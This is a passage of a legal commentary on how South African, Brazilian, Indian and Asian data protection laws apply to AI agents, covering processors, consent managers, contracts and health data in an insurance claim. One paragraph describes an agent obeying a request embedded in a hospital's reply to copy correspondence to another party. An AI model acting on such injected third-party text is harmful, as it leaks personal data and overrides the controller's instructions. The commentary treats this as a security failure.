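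The restaurant cannot claim the exemption either. *Checkout, but make it AI*, a commentary on shopping agents by the South African law firm ENSafrica, warns that POPIA makes organisations responsible for personal information in their possession even if they never asked for it. The warning is about customers who confide in a shop's own chat assistant, but it applies equally to a note from a customer's agent. Dietary requirements in such a note can reveal a health condition or a religion, which POPIA protects more strictly.

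An Indian restaurant would find it harder to comply. It needs consent or one of the Act's listed uses, and the closest listed use covers data that the person volunteered herself, which the friend did not do. An agent that wrote "one guest cannot eat gluten", without a name, would avoid most of this problem.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern when an agent's actions affect people who have never dealt with it. The law doesn't require anyone's consent for the part of the task that is exempt.

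Hong Kong expects more of individuals, at least as advice. Five of the nine recommendations in the PCPD's guidance on agents also apply to individual users, who should avoid collecting too much data, keep it accurate, limit how long they keep it, get consent before using it for new purposes, and secure it. The recommendations on transparency, access requests, risk assessment and internal governance are for organisations only. Section 52 probably exempts the birthday dinner from the principles behind the five, so they are only good practice there, though they reflect legal duties for the catering business. They are still useful for the dinner, because only the user can delete old notes about the friend from the agent's memory.

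### What the supplier is

The agent's supplier could be the user's processor, a controller, or neither. It is neither if the software runs entirely on the user's computer and sends nothing back. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier has a reason to prefer being a processor, because processors have fewer duties.

*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), a study of how smart-home privacy policies address bystanders, found that some brands, including Amazon Ring, treat the device's owner as the controller and the vendor as only a processor. Suppose an agent supplier wrote the same into its terms and a regulator accepted it. India's Act places its duties on the controller, who answers for the processor. Here the controller would be a private person whose processing is exempt, so nobody would owe the friend with coeliac disease any duty under the Act. POPIA does place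 a duty of confidentiality directly on processors, but a processor by definition works for a responsible party, and here the Act would not apply to the responsible party's processing.

The label would probably not hold, because the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. The woman decides that she wants a table for seven, but the supplier decides how much of her mailbox the agent reads, which model provider receives it and how long the memory lasts. She can accept those choices or use another service. The supplier therefore looks like a controller for the memory, the logs and the account. It has a better case for being her processor for the booking itself, though the friend gains little from that distinction if the same company stores the result.

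A Korean official has already treated a supplier this way. 서 found a security document that Pickle had published, under which the company keeps records of card and linked-account use for 365 days. Pickle's operators cannot delete them earlier, even when a customer closes the account. An official at PIPC said this could be a problem if the data remained after its purpose was met or after a user had asked for deletion. Korean law places the duty to destroy such data on the controller, so the remark assumes that Pickle is one. However, the official was commenting to a reporter, not issuing a ruling, and Pickle disputes the facts. 안 (2026) reports in *박채근 피클 대표, 개인정보 1년 보관에 "서버에서도 삭제된다"* that Pickle's chief executive, Park Chae-keun, said on 4 December that data users delete also disappears from the servers. Park added that the company was updating its terms on data.

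At the December briefing about the Korean guide to agents, PIPC's chairperson, Song, made a similar point about smart glasses, which can film everyone in the wearer's view. 안 quotes Song as saying that once the footage reaches a developer or service provider, that company must meet a controller's duties. An agent that reads a user's mailbox is in much the same position, because the mailbox is full of other people's messages.

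### What a shop has to check

A restaurant can accept a booking without revealing anything about anyone, so it has little to verify. A request to disclose or change something is riskier, so the business needs to know that the customer is who the agent claims and that the customer authorised that particular request. If it is wrong about either, it could give personal data to the wrong person.

South African law does not specifically address agents run by individuals. ENSafrica notes that POPIA, the Consumer Protection Act and the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act remain relevant, but none was drafted with shopping agents in mind. It advises retailers that deploy their own AI assistants to tell customers they are talking to an AI and to pass questions about refunds or cancellations to a person. This advice is less helpful when the customer is also using an AI agent.

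South Korean organisations have had to decide quickly how to handle calls from AI agents. Nam (2026) reports in *AI agents bring convenience to consumers, headaches to businesses, government* that the Korea Consumer Agency, which handles consumer disputes, will not give case information to an AI agent, even if the agent supplies personal details or claims authority. Staff will not confirm that a case exists. They explain the restriction, point to the official channels and end the call. The labour ministry's call centre answers agents' general questions about labour law but ends the call when a question requires it to verify specific facts.

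According to 안, the three big mobile carriers also answer general questions but phone the account holder for anything that needs an identity check. A human representative can show a power of attorney and an identity card, but the carriers have no established way to check what authority a customer has delegated to an agent.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues against such refusals, saying that anyone entitled to use a service should be able to delegate that access to an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it. It compares this with the law of agency, under which a human agent owes loyalty and obedience and does wrong by exceeding the authority given. An AI agent that also collected training data for its model provider would commit such a wrong. A Seoul office worker made a simpler argument to Nam, that customers should be able to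 automate their side of customer service because companies automate theirs.

The argument depends on the word "authenticated", and the Korean organisations lack authentication. But they also have other motives for refusing agents. The carriers complain that agents repeat questions and hold up other callers. The fashion shop Musinsa and the railway operator Korail worry about fairness in the sale of limited editions and train tickets, according to *"피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워"* (서, 2026). SK Telecom and KT, two of the carriers that restrict Pickle, lead consortia preparing their own government-backed agents for launch in December, according to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026). The refusals are therefore weak evidence of what data protection law requires.

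The carriers' practice of phoning the account holder is a better guide. Any shop in the three main countries could do the same, though customers would lose some of the convenience they wanted from an agent. The online retailer Coupang admits only agents it has approved in advance, so it knows who supplies the agent but not what a particular customer has authorised.

### India's consent managers

India's consent managers are regulated intermediaries that address one part of this problem. They build on the "account aggregators" of Indian finance, which share customers' records between institutions with their consent, as AZB & Partners explain in *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026).

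Only a company incorporated in India may register with the Data Protection Board as a consent manager. It needs a net worth of at least two crore rupees (20 million, roughly $220,000), sound finances, managers with a reputation for integrity, and independent certification of its platform. The Rules that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued illustrate the service with two banks, and a request works like this:

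1. A bank that has joined the platform asks a customer for consent to process her bank statement, which another bank on the platform holds.
2. She gives consent through the platform and instructs the second bank to send the statement.
3. The second bank sends it in a form whose contents the consent manager cannot read.
4. The consent manager records the notice, her decision and the sharing, and keeps the record for at least seven years. She can see it and withdraw her consent later.

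Although businesses connect to its platform, a consent manager is accountable to the data subject and must act on her behalf under section 6(8) of the DPDP Act. ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026), which cites this section, also calls consent managers "data blind". They must avoid conflicts of interest with controllers and may not subcontract their obligations. The Board can suspend or cancel their registration. The maximum fine for a security failure is 250 crore rupees, according to Lall and Lal's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025).

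Registration opened on 13 November 2026, and the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, launched a portal for applications, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The system has had no real test because the Board has no members to assess applications and the main duties are not due until May 2027.

An AI agent cannot be a consent manager, because it is not a company. Its supplier could set up an Indian company and apply, but running both services would conflict with the Rules in several ways. The dinner agent reads mail, and a consent manager must not be able to read the data whose sharing it arranges. If the supplier is also a controller, it would have a conflict of interest between the two roles. Sending consent requests to an outside model provider to interpret might also count as subcontracting.

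Keeping the agent and the consent manager separate looks more promising. The woman could record her decisions with a registered consent manager, and her agent could point a shop to that record. The shop would then rely on a regulated company instead of an unknown caller. According to a legal Q&A on Mondaq, a business cannot refuse valid consent merely because it came through a consent manager. This would not address all the concerns of Korean call centres, since consent to process a bank statement does not authorise an agent to cancel a phone contract. The shop would also have to join the platform first.

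### Whether an agent can consent for its user

Section 20 of South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract, and presumes that the person using it is bound even if they did not review what it did. POPIA defines consent as a "voluntary, specific and informed expression of will". Section 11 requires that consent to come from the data subject or, for a child, from a competent person, and has no equivalent of the rule on electronic agents.

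The Indian Rules deal more fully with substitutes who act for someone else, and every substitute they provide for is human. A parent consents for a child, and a controller must check that the parent is an identifiable adult. A guardian consents for some people with disabilities, and the controller must verify the guardian's appointment. People may nominate others to exercise their rights, but rule 14 limits nominees to "individuals".

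An agent can still communicate a decision its user has made. If the woman reads a shop's notice and tells her agent to accept it, the agent's click expresses her will much as her own click would. But if she told the agent in March to accept whatever it needed to, and in August it accepts a shop's notice that only the agent has read, her will was neither specific to that shop nor informed about it.

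An agent with detailed settings, such as "never agree to marketing" or "ask me before sharing health data", falls between these cases. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026), written about European law, argues for treating such an agent as decision support "rather than a legal proxy". The user would set a profile, review the important decisions and be able to audit the rest. Refusals are simpler to automate, since an agent that wrongly declines marketing does its user little harm. Acceptances have to meet the definition of consent, and a profile set months earlier may not be specific enough. The profile also reveals a lot about the user, so the paper recommends storing it locally.

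The agent can't consent for the friends, because the woman couldn't either. The friends didn't give her authority over their data by replying to an invitation.

All three laws require the controller to prove consent, so the business bears most of the risk when it is unclear whether a click was valid consent. The restaurant in Cape Town doesn't need the woman's consent to take her booking, because section 11 of POPIA also allows processing that is necessary for a contract with her. If its form has a separate box for marketing and the agent ticks that too, the restaurant will have a record of the tick but may be unable to show that she saw the box.

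## Contracts and instructions along the chain

A restaurant that takes a booking from a customer's agent has no contract with the agent's supplier and rarely needs one. The travel insurer does need contracts with the companies that handle its customers' files on its behalf. Some rules apply to these companies, known as processors, through their contracts with the controller, which here is the insurer. Other rules bind processors directly, so a regulator can act against them whatever the parties signed.

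### What the three statutes require

Section 21 of POPIA, as published in the Government Gazette, requires a written contract between controller and processor. The contract must ensure that the processor maintains the security measures in section 19, which include identifying foreseeable risks, setting up safeguards, regularly checking that they work and updating them. Unlike European law, the Act does not require clauses on purpose, duration or deletion.

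Section 20 applies even without a contract, to "an operator or anyone processing personal information on behalf of" a controller or processor. Such a person may process the data only with the controller's "knowledge or authorisation" and must keep it confidential. On this wording, knowledge alone is enough, so a platform that emails the insurer to announce a new model provider may go ahead even if nobody at the insurer agreed. The section also makes an exception for "the proper performance of their duties", which a platform could cite if it passed claims to a model provider without telling the insurer. Those duties presumably depend on the contract, so a vague contract makes the exception wide.

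Brazil relies on instructions more than on contracts. Article 39 of the LGPD (compiled text, gov.br) requires the processor to follow the controller's instructions and the controller to verify that it does. Article 37 requires both to keep records of their processing, whereas section 17 of POPIA requires this only of the controller. Article 46 requires both to take security measures. Article 47 extends that duty to anyone else who takes part in a phase of the processing, and the duty continues after the processing ends.

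ANPD recommends that a contract cover the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data, and each party's rights and responsibilities. The LGPD does not expressly require a contract, as ANPD acknowledges in its guide, but the guide also lists signing one among the processor's obligations. The guide is not binding, so a missing contract is probably not an infringement in itself. However, it leaves the insurer with little evidence of its instructions to the processor.

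Section 8(2) of India's DPDP Act lets a controller use a processor "only under a valid contract", but does not require the contract to be in writing. Rule 6, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, requires the contract to include an "appropriate provision" for reasonable security safeguards. The minimum safeguards include encryption or masking, control over access to the computers the processor uses, and logs of who has viewed the data. The Act puts almost no duties on the processor and leaves the controller answerable for the processor's work, so a good contract matters more to an Indian controller than to a Brazilian one.

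The Indian Rules may also conflict with "zero data retention", a term that privacy lawyers often ask for and some model providers offer business customers. Under this term, the provider deletes each call once it has answered. Rule 8(3) requires the controller to keep the personal data, traffic data and logs from any processing for at least a year, including processing by a processor. In the ministry's cloud example, the controller must make sure the cloud provider keeps them too. An insurer could argue that its own logs satisfy the rule if they hold a complete copy, and that the example concerns a company that stores the original records. The text of the rule supports that reading, but the example does not distinguish between processors that store the original records and those that do not.

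### When a processor hires another company

A platform that hosts agents often buys its language model from another company, and the laws differ on what the platform must do before using such a sub-processor.

| Law | Contract between controller and processor | Before a sub-processor starts | Duties that bind the processor directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPIA (South Africa) | Written, covering security | Controller's knowledge or authorisation | Confidentiality, reporting breaches to the controller |
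| LGPD (Brazil) | Not expressly required | Nothing in the statute; ANPD recommends authorisation | Instructions, records, security |
| DPDP Act (India) | Valid contract with a security provision | Nothing | Almost none |
| PIPA (South Korea) | Written document, with the processor's name made public | Controller's consent | Staying within the outsourced work, security |
| PIPL (China) | Agreement on purpose, period, method, data types and protection | Controller's consent | Keeping to the agreement, security, return or deletion |
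| PDPO (Hong Kong) | Contract "or other means", covering retention and security | Nothing | None |

The LGPD has no term for a sub-processor. ANPD concludes that this does not make sub-processors unlawful, since one processor can work under another. Brazil's Attorney-General's Office, AGU (2022), reached the same conclusion in an opinion on public contracts, reasoning that no legislation prohibits the arrangement, and recommended that contracts include a clause on subcontracting.

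ANPD advises a processor to get the controller's formal authorisation before hiring another company. A general authorisation covers a kind of service, such as outside technical services like cloud storage, while a specific one names the company and the purpose. The advice is meant to protect the processor. If it hires another company without permission, a regulator might conclude that it ignored the controller's instructions and hold it liable as a controller.

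Under the guide, a sub-processor "may be" treated as a processor for the work it was hired to do. According to a board vote at ANPD, staff followed legal advice to keep "may be" instead of "is". A translation company several steps down a chain of agents therefore can't be sure whether it has a processor's duties to follow instructions and keep records, but the security duty in Article 47 applies to it either way.

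In South Africa, section 20 applies to a sub-processor because it covers anyone working for a processor. The law is less clear about who must sign the security contract. Section 21 describes a contract between the controller and "the operator", while section 20 mentions operators separately from those who work for them. This suggests that a model provider hired by the platform is not an operator, so the insurer does not need to sign a contract with it. The insurer should still require the platform to impose the same security terms on the model provider, because section 19 makes the insurer responsible for information under its control.

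India's Act contains no rule on sub-processors. The government's 2022 draft bill would have let a processor hire another one under a valid contract if its own contract with the controller permitted this, but Parliament enacted a version without that sentence. A lawyer could argue that the remaining words still cover the model provider, because they apply whenever a controller engages, uses or "otherwise involve[s]" a processor. The model provider would then need a valid contract too, though the Act does not specify with whom.

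South Korea and China are stricter. Article 26 of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) requires a document that sets out the outsourced work and forbids processing for other purposes. The controller must publish a description of this work and the processor's name so that people can check who holds their data. It must also train and supervise the processor. Since 2023, a processor has needed the controller's consent to outsource the work further. Article 21 of China's PIPL also requires this consent, and it requires the processor to return or delete the data if the contract never takes effect or is invalid.

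Hong Kong regulates processors only through the controller. If a platform loses a claim file, the privacy commissioner can act against the insurer but has no data protection principle to enforce against the platform.

### The contracts that the travel claim needs

Each step in the chain that sends personal data to a company working for the insurer needs its own agreement, and most of these agreements must be in place before the first customer files a claim.

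| Hop | Contract | Who signs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosting platform | Processor contract with security terms | The insurer and the platform | Before the first claim |
| 2. Model provider | Processor contract, or a sub-processor contract plus the insurer's permission | The insurer, or the platform if it chose the provider | Before the first claim |
| 3. Translation tool | Written in South Africa, valid in India, recommended in Brazil | Nobody, unless someone approved the tool earlier | Too late once the agent makes the call |
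| 4. Hospital | None required between two controllers | The insurer and the hospital, if they have a billing agreement | Optional |

At hop 1, each of the insurer's local companies is the controller for its own customers. A contract signed only by the group's head office may not satisfy section 21 of POPIA, which requires a contract with the responsible party itself. The group can fix this by signing on behalf of the local companies or by naming them as parties. The Indian company must also ensure that the contract covers keeping logs for a year.

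At hop 2, who signs the contract with the model provider depends on who chose the provider. If the insurer opened the account and the platform only connects to it, the insurer signs and the provider is the insurer's processor. If the model comes with the platform, the platform signs and the insurer gives permission in the hop 1 contract. In Brazil, that permission can be general. In South Africa, the insurer's knowledge of the arrangement would be enough for section 20.

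Whoever signs the contract, it has to contain the instructions meant for the provider as a company. The instructions an agent sends with each call go to the model, which does not control the provider's servers, so a line in the prompt such as "do not store this medical report" has no effect on them. Article 39 of the LGPD requires a processor to follow the controller's instructions, and a lawyer might argue that a sentence in a prompt is one. However, nobody at the provider reads prompts in the ordinary course of business, so it makes sense to put instructions about storage in the contract or the account settings.

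At hop 3, the translation company's status also depends on who hired it. In one of ANPD's examples, a shop called Kilo runs a prize draw. A software company, Lima, stores the entries, and Kilo hires another company, Oscar, to hold the draw using that data. Oscar is a processor and not Lima's sub-processor, because Kilo hired it directly. By that test, the translation company is the insurer's processor if the agent called it in the insurer's name. If the platform runs the registry and pays the tool providers from its own account, the translation company looks more like the platform's sub-processor. The insurer may not know which applies until it checks whose credentials the agent used.

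### Where the contracts run out

The agent at hop 3 sends the report within seconds of finding the translation company, and nobody negotiates a contract in that time. In India this will put the insurer in breach of section 8(2) once that duty takes effect. In Brazil the insurer breaks no express rule about contracts but has trouble complying with Article 39, because it can't verify that a company it doesn't know about follows its instructions.

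Section 21 of South Africa's data protection law requires a written contract only with an operator, and a company is an operator only if it acts under a contract or mandate. If the tool call amounted to a mandate, the insurer has broken section 21 by having no written contract. If it did not, section 21 doesn't apply and, oddly, the insurer that took less care seems to have fewer duties.

Other provisions limit the effect of the gap in section 21. Section 20 covers "anyone" who processes data on the controller's behalf, so the translation company owes a duty of confidentiality even if the Act doesn't name its role. Section 19 still requires the insurer to take reasonable measures against unlawful access to information under its control, and sending a medical report to an unknown company would be hard to defend as reasonable. An insurer would therefore be unwise to rely on the gap. The gap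 matters more to the regulator, which would have to argue about whether the insurer's measures were reasonable instead of simply asking to see the contract.

At hop 2, the insurer does have a contract with the model provider, but the provider wrote it. Large providers publish standard terms, usually with a separate data processing agreement and a list of sub-processors, and most customers accept them unchanged. The insurer's "instructions" then consist largely of its agreement that the provider may do what the terms describe. European regulators have long faced the same practice in cloud computing. It doesn't necessarily make the provider the controller, because the insurer still decided to use the service, for its own purpose, on those terms.

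The provider can change the terms. If it announces on a web page that it will keep inputs for longer, and the insurer does nothing, the insurer has apparently given a new instruction. Section 20 of POPIA allows this if the insurer knew of the change. Article 39 of the LGPD is harder to satisfy, because it requires the processor to follow instructions that the controller "provided", and an insurer that stays silent has provided none. An insurer can reduce the risk with a clause that fixes the terms on storage and reuse, or one that lets it end the contract before a change takes effect. A small insurer may have to accept whatever the provider offers, and in India it would then be responsible for work done on terms it could not change.

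The hospital at hop 4 is a controller with its own duties. It takes no instructions from the insurer, and its agent selects which records to send. None of the three laws requires a contract between two controllers that exchange data. So if the insurer's agent requests only the dates of the stay and the hospital's agent returns the whole discharge summary, the hospital has not broken a contract, and the insurer has data it did not request.

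The insurer's agent can also pick up instructions from the hospital's reply, because the model reads the reply and sometimes acts on requests in it. If the reply contains a request to copy future correspondence to the hospital's billing contractor, the agent might do so. The platform that runs the agent would then be processing data on the instructions of the hospital, or of someone who had tampered with its message. Article 39 of the LGPD has no provision for that. The insurer would probably have to treat it as a security failure, since a processor that obeys text from third parties is not meaningfully acting on the controller's instructions.

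### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the first version of its guidance on the responsible use of AI agents on 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first framework in the world with a comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

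The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It describes the supply chain, from model developers through platform and tool providers to the deployer and its users, and notes that one organisation can fill several of these roles. Within a company, IMDA suggests specific tasks for managers, product teams, security teams and users. A case study from PwC Singapore shows how the firm divides responsibility for a report-writing agent among its staff.

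The framework leaves companies to divide responsibilities among themselves. IMDA advises an organisation to make clear in its terms or contracts with outside parties who has which obligations, and to consider provisions on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises the organisation to reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance. IMDA provides no model clauses and no default division of obligations for parties that have agreed nothing, so an insurer would have to decide for itself whether a tool provider or a platform should check a sub-processor.

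IMDA's framework recommends asking for disclosures about how an outside agent handles data. It also suggests technical features such as limited-scope access keys, a separate identity token for each agent, and logs of tool calls. An insurer could write these into a contract, which would make South Africa's requirement that the processor maintain security measures more specific. If a provider does not offer them, IMDA suggests building an alternative in-house or keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

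### Giving the agent's choice a contract

The simplest way to deal with hop 3 is to limit the agent to a list of approved tools. AEPD's catalogue of vetted services is one version, and IMDA recommends another for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If the insurer signs a contract with each company before adding it, the list satisfies section 21 of POPIA and section 8(2) of the Indian Act, and the insurer knows which companies' conduct to verify under Article 39 of the LGPD.

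A list of tools approved for security reasons doesn't ensure that a contract covers each one. An engineer may approve a translation server because its code is safe and its operator is well known, without asking the operator to sign a contract. The list should therefore record which contract covers each tool and which kinds of data the contract allows. It also needs regular review, because a tool provider can change its own suppliers after the insurer has approved the tool. A contract clause requiring notice of such changes would help. In South Korea, the insurer would also have to publish the provider's name.

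If the insurer enforces its list of approved tools through a prompt, it depends on the model obeying that prompt. IMDA advises companies to block forbidden tools at the system level instead, so the agent cannot call them. A block is also better evidence if a regulator asks what the insurer authorised, because it works the same way every time.

General authorisation takes less work, and it suits a platform better than an insurer. The insurer permits the platform to hire certain kinds of tool providers, and the platform signs a contract with each one. Under section 20 of POPIA, the translation company then works with the controller's authorisation, although nobody at the insurer has heard of the company. The ANPD's guide also supports this arrangement, but its example of a general authorisation covers a known category of technical services. "Translation providers that have signed our security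 terms" is such a category, while "any tool the agent finds useful" authorises almost anything and would be a weak defence.

General authorisation has another weakness when an agent chooses the sub-processor. European law, which ANPD quotes as a comparison, lets a controller authorise sub-processors in general terms, but the processor must announce each planned addition so that the controller can object. The LGPD has no such rule. An insurer could put one in its contract, but an agent that picks a tool and uses it within seconds leaves no time to object. The notice period would have to run when the platform adds the tool to its registry, before any agent can call it.

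General authorisation is also not enough if the insurer's agent calls the translation company directly in the insurer's name, because the authorisation only allows the platform to hire sub-processors. The translation company is then the insurer's own processor, and the insurer needs its own contract with it.

An agent could instead accept the translation company's terms itself, and contract law can support this. South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act lets electronic agents form contracts. It also accepts an electronic document as "writing" if people can use it for later reference, so the insurer's system should save a copy. India's Information Technology Act, 2000 accepts contracts formed electronically and attributes a message to a person whose system was programmed to send it automatically. Brazil doesn't expressly require a contract, so accepting terms there mainly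 adds evidence.

The main obstacle is the content of the terms. Section 21 of POPIA requires a contract that ensures certain security measures, and a short set of terms that disclaims all responsibility for security fails that requirement. India's Rule 6 requires an appropriate security provision in the contract. If the tool is free, the contract may also be void in India, where an agreement is generally valid only if each side gives something in return. The insurer's promise to follow the tool's rules of use might be enough. If the insurer instead gives permission to train on the medical report, the contract may be valid, but the translation company becomes a controller for the training.

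The insurer's lawyers could choose clauses in advance, and the agent could accept only terms that contain them. A language model can compare the documents, but it can also misread one, and the insurer would bear the consequences. The comparison would be more reliable if the clauses were standard and had an identifier that software could check. Before listing a tool, a registry could require its provider to sign the same clauses as every other provider, for the benefit of anyone who calls the tool. Article 50 of the LGPD would let companies or their associations write good-practice rules that include specific obligations for each party, and ANPD may recognise these rules. POPIA similarly provides for codes of conduct, which can clarify how the Act's conditions apply in a sector. Neither the rules nor the codes would replace a contract that the statute requires, but each could settle what the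 contract should contain.

In China, a processor must return or delete the data if its contract with the controller turns out to be invalid. The three main laws do not expressly impose this duty, so an insurer that lets its agent accept terms should look for a clause that requires deletion even if the contract is invalid. Such a clause may fail, because a court that finds the whole contract void may also strike out the clause.

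The remaining option is for the agent to refuse any tool that nobody has approved. This is consistent with every statute compared here, since no data goes to a company without a contract. IMDA advises denying an agent's new actions by default when no approval policy covers them. In its case studies, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, runs an extra trust check on a newly connected tool server before first using it, and the drug company MSD confines the agents built into its suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems unless MSD decides otherwise.

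After a refusal, the customer with the broken hip has to wait while a person at the insurer finds or approves a translator. Requiring a person to approve every unfamiliar tool may also lead to what IMDA calls alert fatigue, where people click "approve" without reading. Such an approval might still count as authorisation under section 20 of POPIA, but it would not produce the written contract that section 21 requires.

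The insurer can reduce refusals by giving unfamiliar tools less data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, runs a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use and sets the maximum total payment. The agent works with reference codes, while secure hardware handles the real figures. The credential gives precise authorisation for one task and one period, which would suit section 20 of POPIA well.

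Personal data is harder to remove from a medical report than from a payroll, because the translator needs the text. The insurer's system could remove the name, the passport number and the hospital before sending the report. If nobody can then link the text to a person, a contract is unnecessary. But a report on a foreign tourist who broke a hip on a known date may still identify one patient, and the insurer keeps the file that links the report to that patient. A cautious insurer would remove the identifiers and also sign the contract.

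## Consent and purpose when the agent chooses its own steps

A contract obliges the translation company to protect the medical report. The insurer also needs a legal basis for processing the report, and may use it only in ways that fit its original purpose for collecting it. Legislators wrote both rules for companies that decide what they will do with data before they collect it, but an agent decides much of that afterwards.

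### The legal bases in the three laws

Section 11 of POPIA lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and Article 7 of Brazil's LGPD lists ten. Under India's Act, the basis must be either consent or one of the nine "legitimate uses" in section 7.

| Basis | POPIA | LGPD | DPDP Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract with the data subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legitimate interests of the controller or a third party | Yes | Yes | No |
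| Legal obligation | Yes | Yes | Only duties to disclose information to the state, and court orders |
| Protecting the person | The data subject's legitimate interests | Life and physical safety; care by health professionals | Medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters |
| Public functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others | None | Research bodies, legal proceedings, credit protection | Employment; data the person volunteered |

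Two legal bases let a company use personal data without asking the person first. The contract basis covers what the company must do to keep its side of an agreement with the person, and legitimate interests cover the company's own good reasons, such as detecting fraud. Indian insurers can't rely on either, so they need consent, or a use listed in the law, for work that a South African sister company can do under the insurance contract.

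ELP's *Your contract is not a consent form* (2026) treats this gap as deliberate. The law firm thinks Parliament assumed that most modern contracts are standard forms nobody negotiates, which makes them a poor substitute for consent. King Stubb & Kasiva, another Indian firm, nevertheless advises insurers that contractual necessity or a statutory obligation is a better basis for settling claims than consent. The Act does not support that advice, because section 7 has no contract basis and its clause on legal obligations covers only disclosure to the state. The firm's worry about consent is fair, though, because the Act requires consent to be "free" and "unconditional", and a customer who has to tick a box to get her hospital bill paid has little free choice.

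The Indian insurer has a better argument under section 7(a). It lets a controller use data that a person has "voluntarily provided" for a specified purpose, unless she has indicated that she does not consent. In one of the section's illustrations, someone messages an estate agent for help in finding a flat, and the agent may use the details in the message to look for one. Filing a claim in an app is much the same. It is less certain that a customer provides a medical report voluntarily when the insurer won't pay without it. The Act defines "specified purpose" as the purpose in the notice given to the person, so this basis may require a notice, although the illustrations mention none.

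Section 17 might go further. It lifts most of the controller's duties, including the need for a legal basis, where processing is "necessary for enforcing any legal right or claim". A court would more likely limit this exemption to disputes, such as a lawsuit over a rejected insurance claim, than extend it to filing the claim. Filing a claim does, in a sense, enforce a right, but so does asking for goods one has paid for, and an exemption that broad would bring back the contract basis that Parliament left out.

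### The medical report at hops 2, 3 and 4

South Africa and Brazil have extra rules for health data, so the insurer has to meet two requirements in South Africa and choose from a shorter list of legal bases in Brazil.

Section 26 of POPIA bans the processing of health information unless an exception applies. Section 32 lets insurers process it where necessary to perform an insurance agreement, or to assess a risk they are about to insure if the person has not objected. The insurer still needs a legal basis under section 11, which its contract with the customer provides. The Information Regulator's *Regulations under Section 112(2)(c) of the Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2026), in force since 6 March, apply to insurers and their "applicable operators". They mostly repeat the Act, including its condition that whoever processes health data must be under a duty of confidentiality,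 but add a requirement to dispose of health records safely.

Section 32(5) limits this exception in a way that an agent could easily miss. It bars processing information about inherited characteristics except for a serious medical interest or research. The wording is obscure, but if a discharge summary mentions a hereditary bone disease, the insurer might not be allowed to use that sentence, even to settle the claim.

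For sensitive data, including health data, Article 11 of Brazil's LGPD replaces the ten bases with a shorter list that omits legitimate interests. The insurer's best option is the basis for exercising rights, "including in a contract", which applies only if the processing is indispensable for exercising them. Without such a basis, the insurer needs consent that is specific and stands out from the rest of the form.

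A legal overview on Mondaq notes that India's Act has no separate category for health data, although an early draft did. The medical report therefore has the same status as the customer's email address. Under the Act, sensitivity matters only when the government decides which controllers have extra duties. For now, the 2011 rules apply, and they treat medical records as sensitive and require written consent to collect them. Medical records will lose that status when the new Act takes full effect, but patients will gain stronger rules on consent in general.

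| Transfer | South Africa | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 2: whole file to the model provider | Contract, plus the insurance exception | Contract; exercise of rights for health details | Volunteered data, or consent |
| Hop 3: report to the translation tool | The same, if necessary | The same, if indispensable | The same |
| Hop 4: name, passport number and dates to the hospital | Contract | Contract | Volunteered data, or consent |
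| Hop 4: medical details from the hospital | Contract, plus the insurance exception | Exercise of rights | Consent |

A controller does not need a new basis each time it uses a processor, because the processor's work is part of the controller's own processing. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what is "necessary". At hop 2 the insurer needs the report read, but the model provider hardly needs the customer's bank details in every round. Section 10 of POPIA requires data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for the purpose, and sending a complete file seven times is hard to defend when a developer could have removed the irrelevant parts. At hop 3 the insurer needs a translation of the report, which the translator can produce without seeing the patient's name.

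The laws differ most at hop 4, where the data comes from somebody other than the customer. Section 12 of POPIA requires an insurer to collect data directly from the person, with exceptions that include consent, the insurer's legitimate interests, and cases where direct collection is not reasonably practicable. Checking a bill with the hospital that issued it probably falls under one of these exceptions. Article 11 of Brazil's data protection law prohibits controllers from sharing health data for economic advantage, but allows it for financial and administrative transactions that result from health services. That exception seems to cover a bill, but it is a much weaker basis for sharing a discharge summary that nobody requested.

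In India, section 7(a) doesn't apply to the records the hospital sends back, because the customer did not provide them, so the insurer needs her consent. Consent covers only the data needed for the specified purpose. In the Act's example, the user of a telemedicine app agrees to share her phone's contact list, but her consent does not cover the list because the app doesn't need it. By the same reasoning, a customer's consent to "medical records from the hospital" would not cover the parts of a discharge summary that are irrelevant to the claim.

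The claim may also contain data about people who are not customers, such as a daughter listed on the hospital's invoice as the patient's emergency contact. In South Africa and Brazil, the insurer can rely on legitimate interests to process the daughter's name. In India, she has neither consented nor volunteered her data, and no other use listed in the law applies, so the insurer's safest course is to delete her name before giving the agent the invoice.

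### Telling people the purpose

Purpose limitation starts at collection, when section 13 of POPIA requires the insurer to have a "specific, explicitly defined and lawful purpose" related to its own activities. Section 18 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell the customer the purpose and, where needed for fairness, who will receive the data. The insurer may name a category of recipients instead of each company, so "translation services" is enough, and the notice stays accurate whichever translation company the agent chooses. If the insurer collects data from someone other than the customer, as at hop 4, it must identify the source in the notice, which it can give as soon as practicable after collection.

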